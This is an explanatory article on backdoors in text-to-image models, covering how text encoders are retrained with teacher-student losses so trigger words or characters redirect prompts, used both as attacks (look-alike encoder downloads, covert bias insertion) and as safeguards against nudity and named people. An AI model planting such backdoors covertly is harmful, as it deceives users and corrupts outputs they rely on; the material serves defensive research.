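# Protective backdoors in text-to-image models: redirecting harmful prompts to harmless images

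## How text-to-image models read a prompt, and what a backdoor is

A text-to-image model is a program that generates a picture from a written description, called a prompt. It can produce pornography, gore or racist caricature, and developers have tried several ways to prevent this. One is the protective backdoor, where the developer trains the model to produce a harmless picture, such as a cat, when a prompt asks for unwanted content. Other prompts work as they did before. The method comes from computer security, where backdoors are usually used for sabotage.

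Much of the research uses Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model released publicly in 2022. Anyone can download its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves.

### From prompt to picture

Stable Diffusion first splits a prompt, such as "a boat on a lake", into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. A neural network called a text encoder then turns the tokens into numbers. Early versions of Stable Diffusion took this encoder from CLIP, a model that Radford, Kim and colleagues trained on 400 million pictures with accompanying text and described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). CLIP's vocabulary has 49,152 tokens, and Radford and colleagues capped its input at 76 tokens.

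The encoder turns each token into a list of numbers, and these lists together form the prompt's embedding. Each list also reflects the earlier tokens in the prompt, so "lake" gets different numbers in "a boat on a lake" and "a frozen lake". The numbers carry visual meaning because of how Radford and colleagues trained the encoder. They gave CLIP large batches of pictures and captions and adjusted its text and image encoders so that each caption's embedding moved towards that of its own picture and away from those of the other pictures. As a result, the embedding of a caption about a boat is close to those of boat photographs.

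The rest of the system makes the picture using latent diffusion, a design from *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021). A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes the noise step by step until an image remains. Latent diffusion runs these steps on a compressed version of the image, called the latent, which saves a lot of computing. In Stable Diffusion, a 512 by 512 pixel image with three colour values per pixel has 786,432 numbers, while its latent has 16,384.

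A network called a U-Net removes the noise, and it learns to do so from captioned pictures. During training the developers compress a picture, add random noise $\epsilon$ to it, and have the network estimate that noise from the noisy latent $z_t$, the step number $t$ and the embedded caption $\tau(y)$. Training minimises the average squared error of the estimate:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau(y)) \rVert^2\right]$$

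The embedding enters the U-Net through cross-attention layers, each of which computes

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The queries $Q$ come from the half-finished picture, one per region. The keys $K$ and values $V$ come from the prompt's embedding, one of each per token. For each region, the layer compares the query with every key to get a set of scores, which it scales using $d$. It then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1 and returns the weighted average of the values. A region where a hull is forming may thus draw mostly on the token "boat". After the last step, a decoder turns the latent into a full-size image in a single pass.

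The prompt affects the picture only through its embedding, because the U-Net never receives the text. If someone altered the encoder so that "a boat on a lake" got exactly the embedding of "a photo of Rick Astley dancing", every key and value would match those of the Astley prompt, and with the same random numbers the model would produce the same picture. In *Rickrolling the Artist*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022) did nearly this by retraining only Stable Diffusion's text encoder. A prompt for a boat on a lake then produced a picture of Rick Astley if it contained a Cyrillic "o", which looks the same as the Latin letter but has a different character code.

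### What a backdoor is

What Struppek and colleagues had planted was a backdoor, and they present it mainly as an attack. The standard definition is older and comes from work on image classifiers, which assign a label to a picture. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, considered a customer who pays an outside company to train a classifier and tests it before accepting it. A dishonest company has to satisfy two requirements:

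1. On ordinary inputs, the classifier must be at least as accurate as the customer demands.
2. On any input that contains the trigger, a feature known to the company, the classifier must give an answer that an honestly trained one would not give. In the targeted version, the company fixes that answer in advance.

Gu and colleagues tried this with American road signs. They took training photographs of stop signs, pasted a small yellow square, a bomb or a flower onto copies of them, and relabelled the copies as speed-limit signs. The three classifiers mistook 90.3% to 94.2% of stop signs with the sticker for speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on clean photographs was 87.1% to 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a classifier without a backdoor. The researchers also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign, and a backdoored classifier labelled the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95%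 confidence.

Despite those averages, all three classifiers became worse at recognising clean speed-limit signs, the class to which the backdoor redirected stop signs. For the bomb sticker, accuracy on that class fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. A backdoor can look harmless on average and still worsen results for inputs close to its target, so there is reason to check more than the average when a developer plants one on purpose.

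Backdoors had a benign use before anyone applied them to text-to-image models. In *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018) used one as a watermark, a hidden mark of ownership. They collected 100 abstract images, gave each a random label (one was "automobile") and trained a classifier to reproduce those labels. An owner who suspects that a model is stolen can run it on the 100 images and count the matching labels. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, watermarked models gave the assigned label every time, compared with 7% of the time for an unmarked model. The watermark barely changed accuracy on ordinary photographs, which was 93.42% without it, 93.65% when the researchers added it to a finished model and 93.81% when they trained it in from the start. Watermarks trained in from the start also survived attempts to remove them by retraining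 as well as, or better than, those added later.

A picture generator has no labels, so the second requirement becomes that the triggered output must match a target, which may be a prompt, an embedding or an image. Struppek and colleagues point out that a simple success rate is a poor measure of this, since a picture can partly match its target.

Protective use also changes who supplies the trigger. An attacker has to insert an odd character unnoticed into somebody else's prompt, for example through a tool that offers to improve prompts. A developer who wants to suppress nudity can make the word "naked" the trigger, because users who want such a picture will type it themselves. An attacker preserves the model's normal behaviour to avoid detection. The developer doesn't need secrecy but still preserves that behaviour because people want a model that works.

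### Where a developer can stop a harmful picture

A developer can intervene at four points: the training data, the prompt, the model's weights and the finished image.

Removing harmful pictures from the training data makes it harder for a model to learn to draw them. Stable Diffusion's developers trained it on parts of LAION-5B, a huge collection of captioned pictures, and *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, 2023) found that the model produced a significant amount of offensive or disturbing content. But such collections are too large to check by hand. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* lists 170 million examples for the high-resolution stage of training alone. Filtering also has to happen before training, so a developer who later finds that the filter missed something must train again. *Buster* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) cites Stable Diffusion 2.1 as a model that relies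 on filtering its training data.

Filters are easier to add. A prompt filter refuses a request before the model runs, and an image filter inspects the result before the user sees it. Wei, Yuan and colleagues (2025) note in their survey, *Responsible Diffusion*, that both leave the model's weights unchanged, so the quality of permitted pictures does not suffer. Stable Diffusion comes with an image filter, the Safety Checker. It checks images against a fixed list of unwanted concepts, according to *stable diffusion v1 4*, the hosting company DeepInfra's copy of the model's documentation. Zhao and colleagues count 17 concepts. The filter compares each image with these concepts in CLIP's embedding space and blocks the image if it comes too close to any of them.

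A filter of this kind can be effective on a website, because it runs on the company's computers, where the user cannot reach it. But a user who downloads the model can remove the filter. The official release, CompVis' *stable-diffusion-v1-4*, keeps the Safety Checker in a separate folder from the tokenizer, the text encoder, the U-Net and the decoder, and the filter runs only after the picture is complete. *Stable Diffusion Deep Dive*, a university course notebook, teaches students to load the components one at a time, and a program built that way has a filter only if its author adds one. Removing a filter takes no skill in machine learning, and Zhao and colleagues write that external filters "can be easily removed at the code level".

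This weakness led researchers to put the safeguard in the weights. If the text encoder itself turns a request for pornography into the embedding of a cat, there is no separate check to delete, and generating each picture takes no extra time. The protection still depends on what the user can do. Zhao and colleagues assume an opponent who can switch off filters and write clever prompts but lacks the computing power to retrain the model. They do not consider an opponent who replaces the modified encoder with the original, although the encoder is also stored in its own folder.

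A protective backdoor in the text encoder changes which embedding the U-Net receives, but the U-Net can still draw everything it could before. Some other methods, which are not backdoors, change the U-Net's weights so that it can no longer draw a given subject, whatever embedding it receives.

### How researchers measure the result

An evaluation has to cover both of Gu and colleagues' requirements, and no single number does so.

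The most direct measure is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two embeddings $A$ and $B$:

$$\cos(A,B) = \frac{A \cdot B}{\lVert A\rVert \, \lVert B\rVert}$$

A value of 1 means that the two embeddings point the same way, and 0 means that they are unrelated. If the original and the modified encoder give "a boat on a lake" embeddings with a similarity near 1, the modification has barely changed how that prompt is encoded. A successful trigger should likewise bring a prompt's embedding close to the target's. Unrelated texts rarely score exactly 0. With the original encoder, Struppek and colleagues measured an average similarity of 0.22 between ordinary captions containing a trigger character and unrelated target prompts.

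The Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, concerns the pictures. An image-recognition network converts a set of real photographs and a set of generated pictures into embeddings, and the FID compares the averages $\mu$ and the covariances $\Sigma$ (how the values vary together) of the real set $r$ and the generated set $g$:

$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

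Struppek and colleagues compared 10,000 pictures from unmodified Stable Diffusion with 40,504 photographs and measured an FID of 17.05, where lower is better. Because the FID compares whole sets of images, it cannot show whether a particular picture matches its prompt. For example, if a model began drawing trains when asked for boats and boats when asked for trains, its FID would be no worse.

The CLIP score measures how well a picture matches a text. It is the cosine similarity between their embeddings, both computed with an unmodified copy of CLIP. Scores stay far below 1 even for good matches. Pictures that Stable Diffusion made from a prompt scored about 0.30 against that prompt, while pictures made from unrelated captions scored about 0.16 against similar prompts. Some papers report the score multiplied by 100.

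Measuring accuracy on ImageNet tests the text encoder without generating any images. ImageNet contains photographs in 1,000 classes, and Radford and colleagues showed how to classify them with CLIP alone. The text encoder embeds each class name, the image encoder embeds the photograph, and CLIP picks the class whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the photograph's. If a backdoor has accidentally shifted the embedding of "speedboat", CLIP will start to misclassify photographs of speedboats. With its original text encoder, CLIP correctly classifies 69.82% of ImageNet-V2, a later set of test photographs.

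One of these measures can improve while another gets worse. When Struppek and colleagues trained some encoders with an unusually heavy emphasis on the backdoor, the FID improved from the original encoder's 17.05 to 16.39, but ImageNet accuracy fell to 65.77%.

Researchers use automatic detectors to check whether harmful images still appear, which avoids sorting thousands of them by hand. NudeNet detects exposed body parts. Q16 is a broader classifier of inappropriate images and might flag a bloody corpse, for example. Schramowski ran two classifiers, including NudeNet, and counted an image as inappropriate if either flagged it. Schramowski generated ten images for each prompt in I2P, a test bed that *Safe Latent Diffusion* introduced for this purpose.

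The result depends heavily on the detector's settings. Schramowski set NudeNet to count only exposed genitalia and ignore other provocative images, and rejected Stable Diffusion's own Safety Checker because it raised too many false alarms. Another study could also count bare breasts and report a much higher rate of nudity for the same pictures, so figures from different papers are comparable only if they use the same detector and settings.

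## Mapping unwanted words to nothing: the first demonstration

Struppek and colleagues published *Rickrolling the Artist* in 2023 at ICCV, a computer vision conference. They describe an attacker who distributes an altered text encoder from a web address that resembles the official one. They also tried the method as a safeguard, training an encoder to ignore words associated with nudity. The paper covers this experiment only briefly, but later protective backdoors use much the same training.

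The attacker in the paper needs only a copy of the original encoder and a small collection of prompts. The attack doesn't require access to the encoder's original training data or the rest of the victim's image generator. A developer who wants to suppress nudity can do so with the same resources.

### Training a copy against the original

Training begins with two identical copies of the text encoder, a teacher and a student. The teacher stays frozen. Training updates the student, which replaces the original encoder in the finished model.

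The student has to meet two demands. The first is that ordinary prompts keep the embeddings they had before. A quantity called the utility loss measures this on a batch $X'$ of ordinary prompts:

$$L_{\text{utility}} = -\frac{1}{|X'|}\sum_{w \in X'} \cos\big(E(w), \tilde{E}(w)\big)$$

Here $E$ is the teacher, $\tilde{E}$ is the student and $w$ is a prompt. The loss is the negative of the cosine similarity between the two encoders' embeddings of each prompt, averaged over the batch. Minimizing the loss therefore aligns the student's embeddings with the teacher's. Its lowest possible value is −1, when each student embedding points in the same direction as the teacher's embedding of the same prompt.

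The second demand is that triggered prompts move to the target. The backdoor loss measures this on a separate batch $X$:

$$L_{\text{backdoor}} = -\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{v \in X} \cos\big(E(y_t), \tilde{E}(v \oplus t)\big)$$

Here $v \oplus t$ is a prompt $v$ with the trigger $t$ inserted, and $y_t$ is the target text. The student encodes the triggered prompt, the teacher encodes the target, and the loss falls as the two embeddings become more similar. The target's embedding has to come from the teacher, which is the original encoder, because the U-Net was trained to generate images from that encoder's embeddings.

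Training minimises a weighted sum of the two:

$$L = L_{\text{utility}} + \beta \cdot L_{\text{backdoor}}$$

Struppek and colleagues set the weight $\beta$ to 0.1, so a given change in similarity counts ten times as much for ordinary prompts as for triggered ones.

Training needs only text, since neither loss uses images, and it never runs the U-Net, which is the slow part of the system. Planting one backdoor took about 100 seconds on a V100, a data-centre graphics processor that was already several years old at the time.

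### A worked example

Suppose that the student starts with a similarity of 1.00 to the teacher on ordinary prompts, and that triggered prompts have a similarity of 0.20 to the target. The loss is then

$$L = -1.00 - 0.1 \times 0.20 = -1.02$$

Now suppose that a change to the student's weights raises the target similarity to 0.90 but lowers the similarity on ordinary prompts to 0.95:

$$L = -0.95 - 0.1 \times 0.90 = -1.04$$

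The loss has fallen, so training accepts the trade. If the same improvement had lowered the similarity on ordinary prompts to 0.92, the result would have been

$$L = -0.92 - 0.1 \times 0.90 = -1.01$$

This loss is higher than the starting value, so training would not favor the change. With $\beta$ at 0.1, each gain of 0.10 in target similarity offsets a drop of 0.01 in similarity on ordinary prompts. The gain of 0.70 in the example offsets a drop of 0.07, so the break-even similarity on ordinary prompts is 0.93. In practice, training makes many small adjustments, each intended to lower the loss, rather than comparing finished encoders, but the same ratio applies throughout.

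In practice, the backdoor affected ordinary prompts much less than in the example. Struppek and colleagues trained five encoders, each with a different target prompt, and tested them on captions not used in training. On average, target similarity rose from 0.22 to 0.89, while similarity on ordinary prompts fell only from 1.00 to 0.98. One likely reason is that the trigger was a Cyrillic "o". People almost never type that character in an English prompt, so the student can learn a new response to it without changing much else. Remapping an everyday word might disturb ordinary prompts more.

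### How much weight the backdoor should get

Struppek and colleagues repeated the experiment with other values of $\beta$, and once with the backdoor loss alone. The following table shows some of their averages.

| Training | Triggered prompts: similarity to target | Ordinary prompts: similarity to original encoder | FID | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original encoder) | 0.22 | 1.00 | 17.05 | 69.82% |
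| β = 0 (utility loss only) | 0.26 | 0.99 | 17.68 | 69.11% |
| β = 0.01 | 0.77 | 0.98 | 17.55 | 69.29% |
| β = 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 17.54 | 69.24% |
| β = 1 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 16.85 | 69.03% |
| β = 10 | 0.76 | 0.40 | 140.91 | 8.75% |
| Backdoor loss only | 0.99 | 0.27 | 155.49 | 2.21% |

Without the utility loss, the student redirects triggered prompts almost perfectly but is useless for everything else. A $\beta$ of 10 does nearly as much damage and also makes the backdoor less accurate. Values at the low end produce weak backdoors, but Struppek and colleagues found the training stable for any $\beta$ from 0.05 to 1, so a developer does not have to find the exact setting.

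The row for $\beta = 0$ shows a student trained only to imitate the teacher, with no reward for learning a backdoor. Its FID and ImageNet accuracy were still slightly worse than the original encoder's, and no better than those of the encoders with a working backdoor at $\beta = 0.1$. The small loss of quality in the main experiment therefore seems to come from retraining the encoder rather than from the backdoor. However, both measures are averages over broad sets of pictures, which could hide damage to a small group of prompts. *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers* (2026) identifies such damage in prompts close to the target, even when they contain no trigger.

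Other choices made little difference. Struppek and colleagues replaced the Cyrillic trigger with a Greek, a Korean and an Armenian character, trained on a different set of captions, and tried three other distance measures for the embeddings. Target similarity stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in all these tests.

### Replacing the whole prompt or a single word

The backdoor loss leaves the target text open, and Struppek and colleagues used two kinds.

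A whole-prompt target discards the user's request, because the target text is the same for every training example. A prompt about a kitchen and one about a football match therefore end up with nearly the same embedding once they contain the trigger. One target was "A large knife" and another was "A white fox terrier riding a water slide". The pictures matched their targets well, with an average CLIP score of 0.31 against the target text, about the same as unmodified Stable Diffusion achieved when given target prompts directly. Long, elaborate targets produced a much lower similarity between embeddings, although the pictures still followed the target description.

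A single-word target replaces one word of the prompt and keeps the rest. The developer puts the trigger into one word of each training prompt, and the target is the same prompt with that word replaced. For example, if "photo" in "a dog on a sofa, photo" contains a Cyrillic letter and the replacement is "oil painting", the teacher encodes "a dog on a sofa, oil painting" and the student learns to give the triggered prompt that embedding. Because the target text differs between training prompts, the student has to learn a substitution that works in many contexts, and Struppek and colleagues trained these backdoors for twice as long.

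The trigger can also be an ordinary word. In one demonstration, the trigger was "male" and the replacement was "male" plus another attribute, which the model then added to its pictures of men. In another, the names of politicians produced pictures of other politicians and celebrities. Both show how an attacker could add a bias to a model without being noticed.

To erase a word, the defender replaces it with an empty string, which is text with no characters. If the trigger is "naked", the student might receive "a naked man on a horse" while the teacher receives "a man on a horse". After enough such pairs, the student encodes prompts as if the word were missing. The U-Net then draws a man on a horse, usually clothed because most pictures with such captions show clothed people.

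*BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for backdoors in diffusion models, distinguishes targets that add, delete or replace text in a prompt. Erasing an unwanted word is a deletion in this classification. The paper also treats the loss from *Rickrolling the Artist* as a special case of a general formula, which has an extra term for triggers hidden in the random noise from which a picture starts.

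In a safeguard, the two kinds of target differ in how they treat the rest of the prompt. With a single-word target, the user still gets a man on a horse, but every other word still affects the image. If several words point towards the same unwanted picture, deleting one of them may not be enough. A whole-prompt target removes them all, but it also discards the harmless part of the request, so a false alarm means the user loses the entire picture.

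### Planting many backdoors at once

Blocking one word offers little protection, so the number of backdoors a single encoder can hold matters. Struppek and colleagues planted up to 32 in Stable Diffusion 1.4's encoder, each with its own trigger character.

With whole-prompt targets, the backdoors became somewhat less effective as their number grew, but an encoder with all 32 still reliably produced the target pictures. ImageNet accuracy also fell slightly as backdoors were added, while the FID improved, which surprised the researchers. With single-word targets, the measurements barely changed between one backdoor and 32. This is encouraging for word erasure, which uses single-word targets and needs a backdoor for every word on the list.

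The main limitation was computer memory. Each training step used 128 ordinary prompts and usually 32 triggered prompts per backdoor, or 1,024 triggered prompts for 32 backdoors. Struppek and colleagues had to move these experiments to a machine with larger graphics processors. They tested at most 32 backdoors, but a thorough list of sexual terms, including slang and other languages, would contain far more words.

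The backdoors did not always fully redirect triggered prompts. With whole-prompt targets, parts of the original request occasionally still appeared in the picture, particularly when the trigger was in an extra keyword at the end of the prompt, and the researchers sometimes had to insert the trigger more than once to remove them. Single-word backdoors sometimes failed to change the appearance of celebrities. An attacker can tolerate occasional failures, but each failure of a safeguard may let a harmful picture through.

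A backdoor also stays active when the encoder is used in another system. Struppek and colleagues put their encoder with 32 whole-prompt backdoors into CLIP Retrieval, a search engine for the pictures in LAION-5B, without adapting it. They ran the same search 32 times, changing only the trigger character, and got pictures that resembled the 32 targets. An encoder that ignores words for nudity would presumably ignore them in a search engine too, whether or not its operators wanted that.

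### The same training on a newer model

Struppek and colleagues expected other text encoders to be as easy to alter, but left the proof to later work. Stable Diffusion 3 is a harder case than version 1.4 because it uses three encoders, two related to CLIP and a much larger language model called T5-XXL. Chen, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Just Enough*, trained each encoder separately with the same pair of losses, but with $\beta$ set to 0.9.

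The number of encoders they had to alter depended on the target. To replace the whole prompt, they had to alter all three, which produced the target in 98% of cases, compared with 70% for the two CLIP encoders alone. Altering only the larger CLIP encoder replaced a dog with another object every time. Altering that one encoder raised the FID from 24.46 to 24.82, while altering all three for a whole-prompt target raised it to 25.99.

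Actions were harder. Chen and colleagues tried to turn "pointing" into actions with physical contact between the two figures, but succeeded in only 76% of cases, even with all three encoders altered. They suggest that the arrangement of figures depends partly on the image generator as well as the embedding. A safeguard against violence may have the same problem, since violence often depends on who is doing what to whom.

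These attacks used a Cyrillic trigger, and their targets were whole prompts, objects, styles and actions. Deleting a word most resembles replacing an object, so it may also need only one altered encoder, but the experiments do not show whether it does.

### The evidence on nudity

The measurements so far come from backdoors that swap one harmless subject or style for another. The evidence for removing nudity is much thinner.

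Struppek and colleagues used words associated with nudity as triggers and replaced them with the empty string. They then generated images from prompts that clearly described naked people, once with the original encoder and once with the altered one, and printed the results side by side. In these examples, the images made with the altered encoder did not show the explicit content. On their conference poster, they present erasing terms and concepts as a third use of the method, alongside overriding prompts and changing attributes.

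Example pictures can show that the method works at least sometimes, but not how often. Struppek and colleagues do not report a removal rate, which would have required generating many pictures from many prompts and counting how many a detector such as NudeNet flagged before and after the change. They also do not report the FID or ImageNet accuracy of the encoder with the nudity triggers. The small losses measured with a Cyrillic "o" as the trigger may not apply to this encoder, because words such as "naked" also appear in innocent phrases like "naked eye".

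Struppek and colleagues also write that other concepts, such as taking a shower, may still lead to pictures containing nudity, a limitation that more pictures would not have removed. A prompt like "a woman taking a shower" contains no banned word, so it counts as an ordinary prompt, and the utility loss trains the student to give it the same embedding as before. The U-Net then draws whatever it drew before, including any nudity that the prompt only implies. Deleting a trigger word does not help either, since "a naked woman taking a shower" becomes "a woman taking a shower".

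Each word a developer adds to the list blocks one more route to unwanted images but also spoils some innocent prompts. Adding "shower", for example, would make the encoder ignore the word in "a bathroom with a glass shower", and the list would still not cover baths, saunas or life-drawing classes.

Struppek and colleagues write that the approach can also remove people's names, violence, propaganda and anything else that specific words or phrases describe. Names are close to ideal targets, since a user who wants a picture of a particular politician will normally type the politician's name. The approach is poorly suited to propaganda because a prompt can describe a propaganda poster in detail without using the word.

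Later research also casts doubt on the empty string as a target. In *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) found that mapping an unwanted concept to a fixed substitute, such as a neutral concept or an empty prompt, is suboptimal because it does not account for how erasing one concept affects others. A better target would still not help with the shower prompt, which never activates the backdoor. Catching that prompt requires a different trigger. Buster, the system by Zhao and colleagues, uses the meaning of the prompt as its trigger instead of a list of words.

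## Replacing a person's name with "human"

Struppek and colleagues had suggested applying their method to people's names, and members of the same team then tested this in *Defending Our Privacy With Backdoors* (Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues, 2023). The trigger is a person's name, and the target is the same prompt with the name replaced by a neutral word, such as "human".

Hintersdorf and colleagues wanted to protect people's privacy. CLIP learned from captioned pictures on the web, many of which show named people who never agreed to such use, so the model associates names with faces. European and Californian privacy laws give people a right to have their data deleted, and the researchers take this right to cover trained models as well as datasets. Retraining a model without one person's pictures is very expensive, but planting a backdoor takes a few minutes and, for the text encoder,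 requires only the person's name.

### Training with a penalty on weight changes

The training uses the teacher, the student and the two losses from *Rickrolling the Artist*, and adds a third term:

$$L = L_{\text{utility}} + \alpha \cdot L_{\text{backdoor}} + \beta \lVert \tilde{\theta} - \theta \rVert$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the original encoder's weights and $\tilde{\theta}$ the student's, so the new term grows as the student's weights move away from the original ones. The coefficient on the backdoor loss is now $\alpha$, which Hintersdorf and colleagues set to 0.6. The coefficient on the penalty is $\beta$, which they set to 0.01 for the smaller of their two text encoders and 0.005 for the larger.

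The penalty is meant to limit damage to ordinary prompts. The utility loss covers only the captions used in training, and a change to the weights could leave those captions intact while distorting others. Because the penalty applies to every change, training should alter the student's weights only as much as the backdoor requires.

To make training prompts, Hintersdorf and colleagues took captions from a LAION dataset and replaced a random word in each with a name. "A boat on a lake" might become "A boat Joe Biden a lake". The teacher encodes "A boat human a lake", and the student learns to produce the same embedding for the prompt with the name. These prompts are often ungrammatical, but they put the name in every position and next to all kinds of words, which presumably teaches the encoder to respond to the name in any context.

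Each of the 400 training steps used 128 ordinary captions and 128 captions with names, regardless of the number of names. This fixed batch size avoids the memory problem of *Rickrolling the Artist*, and each additional name added about 0.07 seconds to the training time.

### The identity inference attack

To check whether a name was gone, the researchers used the identity inference attack, which Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024) describe in *Does CLIP Know My Face?* The attacker has photographs of a person, knows the person's name and wants to find out whether CLIP's training data included that person. In the backdoor experiments, the attack worked as follows:

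1. For each of 20 photographs, CLIP chooses among 1,000 candidate names, each placed after "a photo of", in the same way as it chooses an ImageNet class.
2. The attacker notes which name CLIP picked most often across the photographs.
3. The attacker repeats this with other wordings. If the correct name comes out on top for at least one wording, the attacker concludes that the person was in the training data.

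A model that was not trained on images of the person is very unlikely to pick the right name out of 1,000, so a correct answer is strong evidence that it was.

Hintersdorf and colleagues chose people from FaceScrub, a collection of celebrity photographs, and kept only those on whom the attack succeeded. The attack therefore correctly identified all of them at the start, a true-positive rate of 100%. They altered the text encoders of two models from OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP. The encoders have about 38 million and 85 million trainable parameters. The researchers removed between one and 64 names at once and repeated each experiment ten times.

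### Results for names

The true-positive rate fell to zero in every experiment, with both encoders and any number of names. Embeddings of prompts containing a removed name had a similarity above 0.99 to those of the same prompts with "human" in place of the name. Ordinary captions also kept a similarity above 0.99 to their original embeddings.

The first figure is well above the 0.89 that Struppek and colleagues measured for whole-prompt targets, but this task is probably easier. Only one word has to change its meaning, so the original and target prompts already share most of their content.

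Hintersdorf and colleagues also compared five neutral words in the 64-name experiment: "actor", "adult", "human", "person" and "child". The choice made no difference to the attack or to accuracy, even though all the celebrities were adults. This is weak evidence about which word is best for generating images, because all five words stop the name from matching the face, which is enough to make the attack fail. An image generator, however, would presumably draw a child if the encoder replaced an actor's name with "child".

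Tests on generated images do show differences between targets. *SELECT* (2025) compares the general target "a person" with a substitute chosen separately for each celebrity. The experiment covered 200 celebrities, some erased and some retained, and used software that recognises famous faces. The overall score combines how well the method erases the chosen celebrities and how well it keeps the others. With an erasure method called SPEED, individual substitutes raised the score from 81.99 to 87.99. With another, MACE, they made the erasure more thorough but reduced accuracy somewhat on the retained celebrities, and the score fell from 87.30 to 86.33.

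The model's accuracy on other tasks fell only slightly. In their main text, Hintersdorf and colleagues give two different sets of accuracy losses for 64 names and attribute both to training without the weight penalty. The smaller losses belong to training with the penalty, since their appendix reports an accuracy on ImageNet-V2 of 52.41% with it and 51.78% without it. The following table gives the losses for the smaller model and the results for faces. "Top-5" counts an answer as correct if the right class is among CLIP's five best guesses.

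| What the researchers removed | Weight penalty | True-positive rate of the attack | Loss in top-1 accuracy (points) | Loss in top-5 accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 names (text encoder) | Yes | 0% | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 64 names (text encoder) | No | 0% | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| 64 faces (image encoder) | Yes | 11.56% | 4.73 | 4.42 |
| 64 faces (image encoder) | No | 9.53% | 5.92 | 5.56 |

ImageNet consists mostly of objects and animals, so testing on it might not reveal whether removing some people's names damages the encoder's handling of other names. Hintersdorf and colleagues therefore also had CLIP match FaceScrub photographs to names. After they removed 64 names, accuracy fell only from 53.98% to 52.71%, so the encoder could still associate most of the other names with the right faces.

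### Why faces are harder

Hintersdorf and colleagues also tried the same defence on CLIP's image encoder, which holds information about people too. The trigger is a person's face, and the target is the average embedding of all the faces in FaceScrub. For training, they rotated and recoloured photographs of the person and pasted them at random positions onto unrelated pictures. About 30 photographs of a person were enough.

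The attack on the smaller model failed completely with one or two faces, as it had with names, but still identified about one person in ten with 64. The removal worked much less well on ResNet-50, an older type of image encoder, where the attack identified half of the 64 people when training included the penalty. The penalty preserved some accuracy on ordinary pictures but made the removal slightly less reliable.

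Hintersdorf and colleagues suggest two reasons for this. A name is always spelled the same way, whereas a face changes with angle, lighting and age. Face embeddings also lie close together, so it is hard to move one without moving its neighbours. Their average pairwise similarity is 0.48, compared with 0.30 for captions containing names. Removing 64 faces reduced the encoder's accuracy at naming FaceScrub celebrities from 53.98% to 0.24%.

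When the researchers altered both encoders, the attack failed for every number of people they tested, but altering the image encoder also made the model less accurate. The easier case, altering only the text encoder, is the relevant one for text-to-image models because Stable Diffusion does not need CLIP's image encoder to turn a prompt into a picture.

### Pictures of Adam Sandler

The identity inference attack doesn't generate images, so Hintersdorf and colleagues also tested the method in an image generator. They altered the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4 three times, replacing the names Joe Biden, Adam Sandler and Arnold Schwarzenegger in turn with "person" rather than "human".

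They then generated five portraits of each man with the original encoder and five with the altered one, using the same random numbers. The portraits of Adam Sandler were recognisable with the original encoder. With the altered encoder, the face was someone else's, though the pose and background often stayed similar. Prompts for a portrait of a "person" gave almost the same pictures with either encoder, and ImageNet accuracy stayed at 69.84%.

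The evidence is only a set of examples. The researchers judged the portraits by eye, used one prompt wording and removed one name at a time. They did not count how often a removed person still appeared, or generate images with all 64 names removed.

In *TEA*, Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026) provide such a count for a related method. They too retrained only the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4, but instead of using a backdoor loss, they trained it against a second network, which was trained to distinguish prompts containing a celebrity's name from similar prompts without it. After they erased ten celebrities, face-recognition software identified the named celebrity in fewer than 1% of the pictures. At least 96.8% of the pictures still contained a face, so the model was still drawing people. But celebrities who had not been erased also became harder to recognise. The software identified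 100 of them in 82.6% of their pictures, compared with 89.8% for the original model.

### Why not simply filter the names?

A short program could delete listed names from every prompt without retraining the model. Hintersdorf and colleagues object that the developer would have to distribute the list with the model, and that the list itself is private information. If the names came from people who had asked for deletion, distributing the list would reveal their identities.

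The objection applies only to models that users download, since a company that runs the model itself can keep the list private. For downloadable models the backdoor is an improvement, since nobody can read the names directly from the weights, but it does not keep them fully secret. The defence works by giving a prompt with a removed name almost the same embedding as the same prompt with "human", so anyone with the altered encoder can easily test a guess by comparing "a photo of Jane Doe" with "a photo of human". If the two embeddings are almost identical, Jane Doe is probably one of the removed people. A program could check a whole directory of names this way.

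### Other ways to refer to the same person

Hintersdorf and colleagues expect that a user could still generate images of a removed person by using another name for them, such as "Terminator" for Arnold Schwarzenegger. Like the prompt about a shower, this name should not activate the backdoor, but they did not test it.

Later results on other erasure methods suggest that the danger varies from person to person. *Erasing with Precision* (2025) compares several methods and reports that celebrity erasure generally withstood rephrased prompts, but some methods failed for certain rephrasings of Donald Trump. In *A Concept is More Than a Word*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) argue that a name is only one of many descriptions of a person. For example, "the first Black U.S. president" also describes Barack Obama. They therefore train on varied prompts, such as "a photo of Henry Cavill waving",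 but these still contain the name, and the gain was modest when a request left it out. When they erased the video game character Mario and then described him without naming him, the varied prompts reduced the pictures' resemblance to him only from 38.13 to 33.75 on a scale from 0 to 100.

For future work, Hintersdorf and colleagues propose instead remapping a ball of embeddings, containing everything within a distance $\epsilon$ of the name's own embedding. Any synonym inside the ball would then be mapped to "human" without having to be listed. Choosing $\epsilon$ is difficult because a ball large enough to include "Terminator" might also include other actors or films.

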